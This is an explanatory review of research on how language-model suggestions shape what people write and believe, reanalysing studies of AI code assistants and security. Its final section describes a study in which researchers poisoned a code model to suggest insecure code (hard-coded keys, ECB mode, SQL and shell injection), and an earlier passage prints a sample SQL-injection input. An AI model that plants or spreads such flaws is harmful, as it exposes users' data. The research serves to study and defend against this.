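# How Language-Model Suggestions Change What People Write, Believe and Fail to Notice

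## What is a suggestion effect, and what would count as evidence of one?

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Software companies have built these models into code editors, email programs, word processors and chat services that answer questions. The model offers some text, and a person decides whether to accept, change or ignore it. The result often differs from what the person would have written or concluded alone. Since 2022, researchers in computer security, human-computer interaction and psychology have tried to measure this difference. It is hard to measure because using a model changes several things about a task at once.

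The experiments cover three settings. Programmers write code with an assistant that proposes lines or whole functions, and the researchers check whether the finished program works and whether an attacker could exploit it. Writers compose a post or short essay on a public question, and the researchers look at the position the text takes and what the writer believes afterwards. Reviewers receive model output, such as a summary, an answer or a set of labels, and decide whether it is right. For reviewers, the main measure is the detection rate, the share of errors in the model's output that a person notices and corrects.

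Suggestions also come in different forms. An inline completion appears as grey text after the cursor. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) used a purpose-built tool in which a suggestion appeared about 1.5 seconds after the writer paused, and the writer accepted it one word at a time by pressing the tab key. A chat answer comes all at once, and only when someone asks for it. A pre-filled label is a category that the model has already selected for an annotator, a person who sorts texts or images used to train or test software. A finished draft is a complete document that someone has to approve or edit.

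The forms differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A writer who ignores an inline completion keeps their own text, but an annotator who leaves a pre-filled label unchanged submits the model's label. The forms also differ in whether the person has begun to form a view before seeing the suggestion. A writer usually has when a completion appears mid-sentence, but may not have when opening a finished draft from the model.

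### Two ways of asking the question

A suggestion effect is the change in a person's output or judgment caused by the content of a suggestion. If Y(A) is the outcome when a person sees suggestion A, and Y(B) is the outcome when the same person sees suggestion B instead, the suggestion effect is the average of Y(A) − Y(B) across people. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so researchers randomly assign people to A or B and compare the two groups' averages. For the comparison to work, everything except the content has to be the same for both groups, including the interface, the delay, the length of the text and, as far as possible, how well it reads.

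In a manipulated-suggestion study, the researchers control what the assistant suggests. They may plant a known security hole in a piece of code, or choose which opinion the assistant favors. Jakesch and colleagues set their model to argue to one group that social media is good for society and to another that it is bad, while a third group wrote without an assistant. A difference between the first two groups shows that the content of the suggestions mattered. Comparing each with the third group helps show whether both versions influenced people or only one did.

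An access study, by contrast, compares people who have an assistant with people who do not, without controlling what the assistant suggests. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) ran such a comparison with student programmers in *Lost at C*, and a team at Stanford University ran another. This design is natural for an employer deciding whether to buy the tool, but it gives weak evidence of a suggestion effect because the two groups differ in more than what they read. They also differ in how much they type, how much time they have left over, how often they are interrupted and perhaps how confident they feel. "No suggestion" could be treated as a special case of B, but all else would not be equal.

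### What an access study adds up

The outcome of an access study is a sum, and it helps to write the sum out. Suppose the researchers count the share of finished pieces of work (functions, sentences, answers) that contain a flaw. Then, to a first approximation,

F = u·q·(1−d) + (1−u)·b

Here F is the final flaw rate, u is uptake (the share of the final output that comes from suggestions), q is the share of suggestions that contain a flaw, d is the detection rate, and b is the flaw rate of the person's own work. The term u·q·(1−d) covers flaws that came from the model and went undetected, and (1−u)·b covers flaws the person made unaided.

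Take a programmer who gets 60% of her code from the assistant (u = 0.6), catches one in ten of its flaws (d = 0.1) and makes a mistake in 30% of the functions she writes herself (b = 0.30). With an assistant that is wrong 40% of the time, q = 0.4 and

F = 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.216 + 0.120 = 0.336

which is worse than the 0.30 she would have scored alone. With a better assistant, q = 0.1 and

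F = 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.054 + 0.120 = 0.174

which is a good deal better than working alone. Her scrutiny was identical in both cases, and in both it was poor. An access study would report harm from one assistant and benefit from the other, and nobody could read her carelessness off either number.

Subtracting b from both sides shows why: F − b = u·[q·(1−d) − b]. Access does harm when more flaws slip through per suggestion than the person would have made, that is, when q·(1−d) > b. For this programmer, the break-even point is q = 0.30/0.9, or about 0.33. Uptake changes the size of the harm or benefit but cannot turn one into the other. The table gives F for the same uptake and b at other levels of scrutiny.

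| Detection rate d | F when q = 0.4 | F when q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (catches nothing) | 0.360 | 0.180 |
| 0.1 | 0.336 | 0.174 |
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.150 |
| 1 (catches everything) | 0.120 | 0.120 |

In the right-hand column, every programmer does better than the 0.30 for working alone, even the one who never checks. An access study with a few dozen participants could hardly distinguish programmers who check nothing from those who catch half the errors.

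Two audits cited by Sandoval and colleagues suggest that q can vary this widely, depending on the task the researchers choose. In an audit of GitHub Copilot, a commercial code assistant, 40% of suggestions in security-relevant contexts contained security bugs. In an audit on a standard set of general programming exercises, the figure was around 2%. The ratio is rough because the auditors used different scanning tools and an early version of the product. At q = 0.02, the programmer above would finish with a flaw rate of about 0.13, which would make her assistant look excellent.

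The formula makes two simplifications that matter. It holds b fixed, but Sandoval and colleagues point out that a programmer might accept only safe suggestions and use the time saved to fix other bugs, which would lower b. It also treats the suggestions people accept as a random draw from the ones they see. Someone who rejects bad suggestions at the outset has a lower q among those she accepts, and d does not include this form of scrutiny.

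An experiment that predates language-model assistants has the same structure. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Some students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

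Overall the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. But on the six events that the aid failed to announce, aided students missed 2.44 on average and unaided students missed 0.18. Aided students gave about 11 more correct responses than unaided students on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If people had behaved the same way with an aid that failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%, it would have brought no net benefit. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), a journal article on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that unaided participants outperformed aided ones, so the result evidently depends on which events are counted.

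Skitka could see the weaker monitoring because she knew in advance where the aid would fail and scored those events separately. In a manipulated-suggestion study, researchers also know where the flaws are, because they choose which suggestions contain them. If the flaw rate of the suggestions is q_A in one group and q_B in the other, and uptake is the same in both, the person's own mistakes cancel and the difference in outcome is u·(1−d)·(q_A − q_B). With a flaw in every suggestion for one group and in none for the other, the difference for the programmer in the example would be 0.54, or 0.30 if she caught half of the flaws. The result therefore depends directly on how carefully people check the suggestions. Uptake will probably differ slightly between the groups, since some people will refuse the flawed version, so the researchers need logs of what each person accepted.

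Planting flaws or opinions in a model's suggestions makes a study less realistic. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used a model that pushed one view strongly, because they wanted to know how far such a tool could shift people. Studies like this measure how people respond to planted content when they meet it. Finding out how often people would meet such content in ordinary use requires an audit of the model.

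### How might a suggestion change what a person does?

If a well-run experiment finds a difference between A and B, there are several possible explanations. Most of them predate language models, and more than one can be true of the same person at the same time.

Anchoring is the tendency of a final judgment to stay too close to a value or answer the person saw first. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. They then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10, and 45 in the group whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust away from it too little. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment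 Heuristic* (2006) acknowledges that evidence for this process took a long time to appear, but reports experiments in which people adjusted too little from starting values they had come up with themselves. The wheel experiment is a comparison of A with B, and an unusually clean one, because a number from a wheel carries no information about the United Nations. A model's suggestion generally carries some information about the task, which makes the same pattern of results harder to interpret.

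Automation bias means following a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The research on it comes largely from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots shut it down, compared with one quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, such as this one, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Skitka found both among students using an automated aid. They missed events the aid did not announce, and on average they followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen.

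Researchers disagree about why people do this. Skitka and her co-workers argued that people save attention by relying on the machine's cue instead of searching properly. In a 2010 review that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias and complacency to overtrust, meaning more trust than the system's reliability warrants. Skitka's study complicates the overtrust account because her students, as a group, underrated the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Jovchevski and colleagues allow for both accounts by separating a weak form of the bias, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person has seen it and follows the machine anyway.

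Fixation occurs when seeing one solution makes it harder to think of others. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated a version of it in 1942 by giving people a series of problems that could all be solved by one method, then a problem with an easier solution. According to *Idea Fixation in Design* (2009), they kept using the practised method and failed to notice the obvious one. Jansson and Smith extended the idea to design in 1991. In their study, as described in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017), they asked student designers for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind users and a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of the students a picture of an existing solution. Those students tended to repeat its features, even when a feature contradicted the brief and the instructions warned against copying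 it. Jansson and Smith called this "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". The design students became fixated by seeing a picture rather than by practising a method, as Luchins's subjects had, so their position is closer to that of someone reading a model's draft.

Another mechanism, self-persuasion, affects opinions rather than answers or solutions. A person's attitude moves toward a position because they have expressed it themselves. In the classic experiment, reported in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959), Stanford students spent an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs. The researchers then paid some of them to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Later, an interviewer who did not know what each student had been paid asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among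 students who had not told the story, −0.05 among those paid twenty dollars, and +1.35 among those paid one dollar.

Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance. People who say something they don't believe feel a tension that grows with D/(D + C), where D is the sum of the thoughts that clash with the statement and C is the sum of those that justify it. One dollar adds much less to C than twenty dollars does, so the student paid one dollar feels more tension and reduces it by coming to like the pegs. Daryl Bem's rival account, self-perception theory, does not involve this tension. According to *Self-Perception Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on Bem's work, people infer their own attitudes from what they do, so a student who hears herself praise the task for one dollar concludes that she must have liked it. Greenwald (1975) described how the predictions differ when something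 reminds people of their original attitude. Dissonance theory then predicts more attitude change, while self-perception theory predicts less.

A suggestion may also change a person's mind by giving them a fact or argument that was new to them, which is called informational influence. This need not be a mistake, but it is easy to confuse with self-persuasion, since someone who writes in favour of a position usually meets arguments for it along the way. In the 1950s, Janis and King found that people who improvised a speech against their own view changed their minds more than people who only heard the speech or read it aloud. They suggested that the improvisers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments. To check whether this could explain their own results, Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations in their experiment and had two raters score them. The students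 paid one dollar had not argued any harder or more convincingly than those paid twenty. Informational influence and self-persuasion are harder to tell apart with a writing assistant, because the model supplies arguments that the writer may both learn from and put their name to.

Effort saving is accepting a suggestion because checking or replacing it would take time. Suppose a suggestion has probability q of being flawed, a check takes effort c and always finds any flaw, and an undetected flaw causes a loss L. Checking is then worthwhile only when q·L is greater than c. A person who works this way will check less as the assistant improves and q falls, and will hardly check at all when somebody else bears the loss. This arguably applies to participants in an online study who get the same fee whether or not they catch the flaw.

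Finally, there is reasonable reliance, which means deferring to a source because it is usually right. This raises average accuracy but also lets the source's errors through. In the formula above, with q = 0.1 and b = 0.30, someone who accepts every suggestion and checks none of them (u = 1, d = 0) ends up with a flaw rate of 0.10. That is better than the 0.174 of the programmer who wrote part of the code herself and caught the occasional flaw. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation that works "disuse". We cannot tell from an error alone whether accepting the suggestion was misuse.

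For this reason, Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance". They argue that errors that look like over-reliance can have different causes, and that a label that presumes the cause may lead to remedies that do not work. Jovchevski and colleagues offer a partial test, in which accepting a wrong suggestion counts as automation bias only if the person could have consulted evidence that contradicted it. By this test, a pilot who follows a faulty instruction when his instruments contradict it is biased, but a pilot with no instruments to consult is not. To apply the test to people reading a model's output, an experimenter has to establish what else they could have looked at and how long it would have taken them.

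## Does access to an AI assistant make programmers write less secure code?

The claim that AI assistants make programmers write less secure code comes largely from one experiment at Stanford University. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) reported that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Four other studies have made the same comparison. None found a significant overall loss of security, and in the largest, from 2026, the programmers with an assistant scored slightly higher on security.

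### The Stanford experiment

Perry and colleagues recruited mostly students from two American universities, plus a few professional programmers. After exclusions, 33 participants had the assistant and 14 did not. The assistant was codex-davinci-002, a code-writing model from OpenAI. It ran in a separate window, where participants typed a request and copied whatever they wanted from the reply. Everyone could search the web, had up to two hours, and knew the problems were about security.

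The researchers set six tasks but dropped one because its wording was too vague. For the remaining five, participants wrote Python to encrypt and decrypt a string, to sign a message, and to open files only from one permitted folder. They also wrote JavaScript to add a row to a database and C to turn a number into text with commas. Two raters graded every answer for correctness and security.

The database task gives the clearest example of a security flaw. The program receives a student's name and age and has to store them. A quick way is to build the database command by joining pieces of text: the words `INSERT INTO STUDENTS VALUES ('`, then the name, then the rest. This works for a student called Ana, but somebody could enter `x', 99); DELETE FROM STUDENTS; --` as their name. The quotation mark ends the name early, and a database that accepts several commands at once will store a student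 called x and then delete every record in the table. Programmers call this SQL injection, after SQL, the language of the command. The safe method, a prepared statement, sends the command with blanks in it and passes the name separately, so the database never treats the name as an instruction. Both versions pass a test with ordinary names. One participant asked the assistant for a function that adds a name and an age to the table, got the joined-text version, and copied it into her editor.

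The signing task had the lowest share of secure answers. A digital signature lets other people check who sent a message. The method in this task needs a fresh secret random number for each signature, and anyone who can guess that number can work out the signing key. One of the 33 people in the assisted group (3%) wrote a secure answer, compared with three of the 14 in the control group (21%). The most common mistake in the assisted group was using a library with a poor source of random numbers, and the assistant often picked libraries described as insecure in their own documentation. One participant received such code, added a missing import line, wrote tests showing that the signature worked, and submitted it.

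The table gives the share of fully secure answers for each task and the odds ratio for access from the paper's regression. An odds ratio below 1 means answers were less likely to be secure with the assistant.

| Task | Secure, assisted | Secure, control | Odds ratio | p | Threshold after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 21% | 43% | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Signing | 3% | 21% | 0.13 | 0.166 | 0.02 |
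| Permitted folder | 12% | 29% | 0.58 | 0.562 | 0.05 |
| Database | 36% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.279 | 0.04 |
| Number to text, in C | 21% | 14% | 2.64 | 0.254 | 0.03 |

### How strong is the headline result?

Perry and colleagues pooled all five tasks and adjusted for experience, student status and security classes. The coefficient for access to the assistant was −0.63, with a standard error of 0.33 and a p value of 0.056. This means that if the assistant had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 5.6% of the time, just above the 5% cutoff that researchers conventionally use for significance. The odds ratio for a secure answer is e^(−0.63), or about 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 1.02. If half of all unassisted answers were secure, about 35% of assisted answers would be, though the data are compatible with anything from 22% to just over 50%. The estimate suggests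 a sizeable harm, but the study was too small to rule out no harm.

The interval is probably also too narrow. Each of the 47 participants gave up to five answers, and the regression table lists no term for the individual participant. Someone who is careless on one task is likely to be careless on the next, so five answers from one person provide less information than five answers from different people.

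None of the five tasks showed a statistically significant difference in security between programmers with and without the assistant after correction for multiple tests. Five tests give five chances of a false positive, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p values and compares the smallest with a threshold of 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. Encryption came closest, but its p value of 0.018 was above the 0.01 threshold.

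The significant results in the text of the paper come from separate tests, which look at a different kind of answer for each task. The tests compare the share of insecure answers for encryption (p = 0.017), the share of secure answers for signing (p = 0.039), failures to handle links that lead out of the folder for the folder task (p = 0.019), and SQL injection for the database task (p = 0.041). The correction covers the regressions but not these tests. Some of the tests also rest on very few people. For signing, one group had one secure answer and the other had three, and the chi-squared test is an approximation that works badly with counts this small. Fisher's exact test, which needs no approximation, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the same counts. An abstract of the study on a machine-learning conference's website, also titled *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*,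 has "less secure" where the published abstract has "significantly less secure".

For the SQL injection result, the paper also gives the control group's rate as 7% (one person out of 14) in the text but 21% (three people) in the results table. Only the lower figure produces the reported p value of 0.041. With three people, p would be about 0.32.

Most of the other evidence favors the table. Its entries for the control group add up to 14 people, but they would add up to only 12 if one person, rather than three, had written code open to injection. According to the text, 64% of the control group, or nine people, wrote correct code, and the table reaches nine only if those three are included. Finally, the regression coefficient for this task is −0.88, which is close to the unadjusted −0.85 from the table's counts and far from the −1.95 that a single case of injection would give. Most likely,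 the table is right and the difference is not significant. Perry and colleagues released their anonymized data, which could settle the matter.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings to find the source of each mistake. In the assisted group, 30% made an SQL injection mistake that involved the assistant, and 6% made one that did not. For mistakes involving links out of the permitted folder, the figures were 73% and 15%. So much of the flawed code passed through the assistant. But these people might not have written safe code alone, since half of the control group also gave an insecure answer to the folder task. On the C task, the only one where the estimate favors the assisted group, participants copied none of the assistant's output directly, partly because it kept returning JavaScript or Go.

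### A test for "not much worse"

Sandoval and colleagues gave their 58 students one larger project, a shopping list in C in which each item stores the memory address of the next. The students had two weeks to write eleven functions that add, swap, print and save items. Half of them saw inline completions from code-cushman-001, a faster and less powerful OpenAI model than the one used in the Stanford study. Three of the researchers read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from. They classified the flaws using a public catalogue of software weaknesses and counted as severe any on its list of the 25 most dangerous.

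Their statistical test differs from the usual one. An ordinary test starts by assuming that there is no difference, so a small or noisy study will tend to end in "no significant difference" whatever the truth is. A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the assistant makes things worse by more than a tolerable margin, and the data have to be strong enough to reject this. Medical researchers use it to check that a new treatment does not have unacceptable side effects. With a margin of 10%, the assumption to reject is

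μ(assisted) > 1.10 × μ(control)

where μ is the average rate of flaws. Sandoval and colleagues took the 10% from medical research and acknowledged that software security has no agreed figure.

The results support the claim that assisted code has at most 10% more severe flaws per line among functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly fail to support it among functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The second result matters more because people are more likely to use code that passes its tests. The assisted group's average flaw rates were lower, by up to 22%.

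That advantage depends on counting flaws per line. Assisted students wrote 281 lines on average and the others wrote 248. Using more lines for the same job lowers the rate per line even if the number of flaws is the same. By the paper's totals, the assisted group had more severe flaws per compiling function, 2.21 compared with 2.09 in the control group.

These totals need some care because the table's rows do not add up to them. The rows for the eleven functions sum to 443 severe flaws in 226 compiling functions for the assisted group, and 306 in 169 for the control group. The next table compares the results.

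| Severe flaws per function | Assisted | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling functions, totals as printed | 2.21 | 2.09 |
| Compiling functions, rows added up | 1.96 | 1.81 |
| Compiling functions, all eleven weighted equally | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| Functions that pass tests, totals as printed | 2.24 | 2.14 |
| Functions that pass tests, rows added up | 2.11 | 2.13 |

The assisted group did between 8% worse and 1% better, depending on the method. With 29 people in each group, none of these differences means much, and the paper's conclusion that the effect is small still holds. Its more specific claim, that the assistant adds no more than 10%, holds only for the per-line measure.

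Dropout is another reason for caution. Of the 105 people who signed up, only 58 submitted code that the researchers could analyze. Random assignment makes two groups similar at the start, but dropout can make them differ by the end. Both groups finished with 29 members, so similar numbers probably left, but an assistant might keep weaker programmers from giving up. Something similar may have happened within the submissions. The assisted group had 57 more functions that compiled, and some of these may be the work of students who would otherwise have produced nothing to score. Any flaws in those functions count against the assistant, because similar students' unfinished work in the control group isn't scored.

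The researchers used logs of accepted suggestions to trace the origin of 564 flaws in the assisted group's code. People had written 63% of them, and 36% came from accepted suggestions, either word for word (16%) or with changes (20%). People also wrote 60% of the lines, so the number of flaws per line was about the same in human-written and suggested code, which is the break-even point in the accounting formula given earlier. The researchers also had the model write the project without a human and audited five of the results. Going by the rows of the table, these contained 1.80 severe flaws per compiling function, almost exactly the control group's rate.

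Suggestions did spread some flaws. In one, the program stores the memory address of an item's name instead of copying the text, so it may later read memory that no longer holds the name. For 17 of the 24 assisted students whose final code had this flaw, it first appeared in a suggestion. One student saw it in 69 suggestions and accepted five of them.

### Later studies with Copilot and Gemini

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) asked 25 participants, nearly all students, to write secure solutions to two problems in C. Each participant used GitHub Copilot for one problem and worked without it on the other. A solution scored 100 if it had none of the flaws the researchers looked for and 0 if it had all of them. On the easier problem, a sign-in function, the median score was 81.82 both with and without Copilot. On the harder one, which involved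 processing a file of transactions, it was 54.17 with Copilot and 41.67 without. Scores with and without Copilot did not differ significantly on either problem (p = 0.44 and 0.36).

Asare and colleagues nevertheless concluded that Copilot may help with harder problems. They suggest that people under pressure stop thinking about security, while Copilot's suggestions stay as secure as before. The means support this idea less than the medians do. On the harder problem, the mean score was 6.7 points higher with Copilot (about 0.37 standard deviations), a difference of less than one flaw out of the twelve possible. On the easier problem, the mean was 3.6 points lower with Copilot (about 0.39 standard deviations). These effects, from 18 and 20 valid solutions, are about the same size but in opposite directions. Of the 17 people with valid solutions to both problems, eight did better with Copilot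 and nine without it.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. The researchers hired 159 freelance developers to write part of a small Python web application in which users register, log in, and add or delete links. They asked all the developers to pay attention to security. A third of the developers had no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers checked the 138 working submissions for five security flaws and gave each submission one point for every flaw it avoided. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini.

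In the regression, free Gemini multiplied the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.31 (95% interval 0.88 to 1.93) and paid Gemini by 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25). The overall test of the three groups gave p = 0.077, and the comparison of paid Gemini with no AI gave p = 0.065 after correction for multiple comparisons. Jost and colleagues chose their sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect (f = 0.25). Their reported means and standard deviations correspond to an f of about 0.18, and they analyzed 21 fewer people than planned, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit of this size. The results are much less compatible with harm, as the lower ends of the two intervals show. Some developers in the control group may also have secretly used AI, which would make the groups look more alike than they should. The researchers removed seven who admitted it but could not check the rest.

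AI assistance mainly reduced two of the five flaws. Without AI, 40% of developers stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% of those with free Gemini and 20% of those with paid Gemini. The rates for SQL injection were 21%, 7% and 14%, respectively. Both flaws have a standard fix that a model can easily reproduce. But more than 90% of submissions in every group were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which another website tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a command.

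The paper mainly concludes that AI cannot replace programming experience, but its estimates do not show a very sharp contrast between the two. One standard deviation of experience, about five years, multiplied the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.23 according to the regression table, or 1.43 according to the text. The estimate for paid Gemini is larger than either, although the intervals overlap.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 44 professional Java developers on libraries designed to make software secure, which programmers often misuse. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to count a user's unread emails using OAuth, a system through which people grant an application access to their account. Each developer did one task with Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other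 without it. All of them knew that the researchers would judge the security of their code.

On the email task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For the encrypted connection, 18 of 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it used an outdated protocol or failed to specify a version. The odds ratio for this mistake is about 0.71, with an interval from roughly 0.14 to 3.6, so the data are compatible with Copilot being either a large benefit or a large harm. One developer with Copilot and two without it wrote code that accepts any certificate, which would let an attacker pose as the server. Nobody in either group checked that the certificate belonged to the server they were contacting.

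When everyone fails, the pass rate cannot show whether the assistant helped or hurt. But a count per developer, rather than per program, shows that twice as many developers with the assistant as without it ended up with an email program that worked but was insecure. A program that does not run exposes no one's data, so faster and more reliable coding can put more flawed software into use even when the flaw rate stays the same.

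Mousavi and colleagues also read what the developers had typed to Copilot. Only two had deliberately mentioned security, and five more had copied a phrase about it from the task description. The researchers then asked Copilot to improve the code from 38 of the saved conversations according to security best practices. It corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing server check in 42%, but left several of the OAuth mistakes untouched. Some of the flaws therefore came from the model's limits and others from prompts that didn't ask for secure code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers that combined interviews with observed coding sessions, similarly found that assistants omit security measures unless the user explicitly requests them.

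### Are people with an assistant overconfident?

In the Stanford study, the assisted group also rated its answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did on all five tasks. Among participants with insecure encryption code, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. Participants with insecure answers also trusted the assistant more than those with secure answers, with averages of 4.0 and 1.5 on the folder task. One participant, unsure about a property of the key, said, "I'll trust my AI for now".

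Some of these averages are based on very few people. Raters classed only two control-group participants' encryption answers as insecure, so the 2.0 presumably comes from them. On the signing task, Perry and colleagues contrast a trust rating of 3.53 among insecure answers with 1.0 among secure ones, but only one assisted participant gave a secure answer. Trust and insecure code may also share a cause, since people who know little about security have more reason to trust the tool and are less able to correct it. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 7% for those with experience.

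Later studies found overconfidence with and without an assistant. Developers in the Gemini study rated the security of their solutions at 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with the free version and 5.48 with the paid one, apparently on a seven-point scale, but the average submission avoided only about two of five flaws. Every solution in the study by Mousavi and colleagues was insecure, but developers acknowledged this for only eight of the 44 written without Copilot and three of the 44 written with it. Copilot had no significant effect on these ratings. Asare and colleagues found that participants were more confident with Copilot on the harder problem, where solutions written with it were also somewhat better, but found no clear pattern on the easier one.

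The differences mostly go in the direction the Stanford team reported, so an assistant may well add a little confidence, but the overconfidence people have without one is much larger. Reviews tend to omit this distinction. *Insecure by design?*, a 2026 briefing paper by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, cites the Stanford study as evidence that even experienced developers trust AI output too much. But the study had few professional participants, and on most of its tasks the participants with security experience copied less.

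### Why do the studies disagree?

| Study | People analyzed | Assistant | Language | Security with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | codex-davinci-002 | Python, JavaScript, C | Odds of a secure answer × 0.53 (0.28 to 1.02) |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58, nearly all students | code-cushman-001 | C | Severe flaws per function between 8% higher and 1% lower |
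| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly students | Copilot | C | 3.6 points lower on one problem, 6.7 higher on the other |
| Jost and colleagues | 138 freelancers | Gemini, free and paid | Python | Odds of avoiding a flaw × 1.31 (free) and × 1.54 (paid) |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot with GPT-4o | Java | No secure solution in either condition |

Small samples explain some of the disagreement. If an assistant really cut the share of secure answers on a task from 50% to 25%, an experiment with 33 assisted and 14 unassisted people would detect the drop only about one time in three. Studies of this size often miss real effects, and the statistically significant effects they do find tend to be exaggerated.

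Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap between the Stanford and Gemini results. On the logarithmic scale, the estimates are −0.63 for the Stanford assistant and +0.43 for paid Gemini. The difference of 1.06 is about 2.8 times its standard error, which would be unusual if the true effects were the same. The comparison is rough because one study scored whole tasks and the other scored individual flaws, but differences in the tools, the tasks or the people probably changed the effect.

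The results for SQL injection, which both studies tested, suggest that the choice of assistant explains much of the difference between their findings. If the Stanford results table is right, 21% of the programmers without AI left this flaw in their code in each study, compared with 36% of those using the 2022 model and 7% or 14% of those using Gemini. The studies also differed in programming language and participants, and the Stanford percentages include people who never produced a usable answer, so the model cannot explain the whole difference.

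The task matters even when the model stays the same. At Stanford, the only task that showed no sign of harm was the one in C, which fits the results of Sandoval and colleagues in that language. In a later commentary, *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) cautions that everybody makes so many mistakes in C that an assistant's effect can be hard to detect. He adds that the answer could reverse for server-side web code, where injection and login flaws dominate. The Gemini study used a task of this kind, and its estimates lean toward a benefit. The predicted harm on web tasks has therefore not appeared so far with a better model, but nobody has repeated the Stanford tasks with a newer assistant to separate the effect of the task from that of the model.

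Differences in instructions are a fairly weak explanation for the studies' differing results, because participants in all of them had a reason to think about security. The Stanford participants knew that their problems were about security, and the developers in the Copilot and Gemini studies were either explicitly asked for secure code or knew that the researchers would judge its security. The instructions do limit how far the findings apply, since programmers at work rarely hear that somebody will grade a function for security. Without that reminder, people may check suggestions less, but they may also write less secure code of their own, so a study comparing programmers with and without an assistant could favor either group.

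The five studies do not support the general claim that access to an AI assistant makes programmers write less secure code. One 2022 model plausibly did so on some Python and JavaScript tasks. For Gemini on a small web application, a large harm is unlikely and a modest benefit is more likely than not. These results are not evidence that programmers catch the flaws in the suggestions they accept. In the study by Asare and colleagues, participants accepted about 84% of Copilot's suggestions on both problems, and edited 17% of the accepted ones on the harder problem and 22% on the easier one.

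## What do programmers do when the assistant's code is deliberately insecure?

When researchers plant a known flaw in the assistant's code, they hold the assistant's behavior constant and vary only how people respond. If every relevant suggestion contains the flaw (q = 1 in the accounting formula given earlier), it ends up in a share u·(1−d) of the programs, where u is uptake and d is the detection rate. Uptake cannot exceed 1, so if 90% of the programs contain the flaw, the detection rate is at most 10%. Some people would have made the same mistake on their own, so measuring the suggestion effect still requires a comparison group.

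### Three tasks with planted flaws

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 30 professional developers from three companies. Ten used a generator, which offered a complete block of code in response to a request typed in English in their code editor. Another ten used a completion tool, which offered the next piece of a line they had already begun. The last ten had no AI tool and mostly relied on web searches. Both tools ran on the same model, which the researchers had prepared to suggest insecure code for the tasks in the study. The developers did not know this, and the researchers did not tell them they were interested in security, although the scenario did mention storing users' social security numbers securely.

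The developers wrote three short pieces of Python. The first had to encrypt a social security number, and the tools suggested code with two flaws. One was a fixed key written into the program, which lets anyone who reads the code decrypt the data. The other was an outdated encryption mode called ECB, which reveals patterns because it turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of output. The second had to search a database for students with a given major, and the suggested code was open to SQL injection. The third had to look up a website's internet address by running a system command. The suggested code passed the whole command line to the operating system's shell, so a user could type a second command after the website name, and the computer would run it too.

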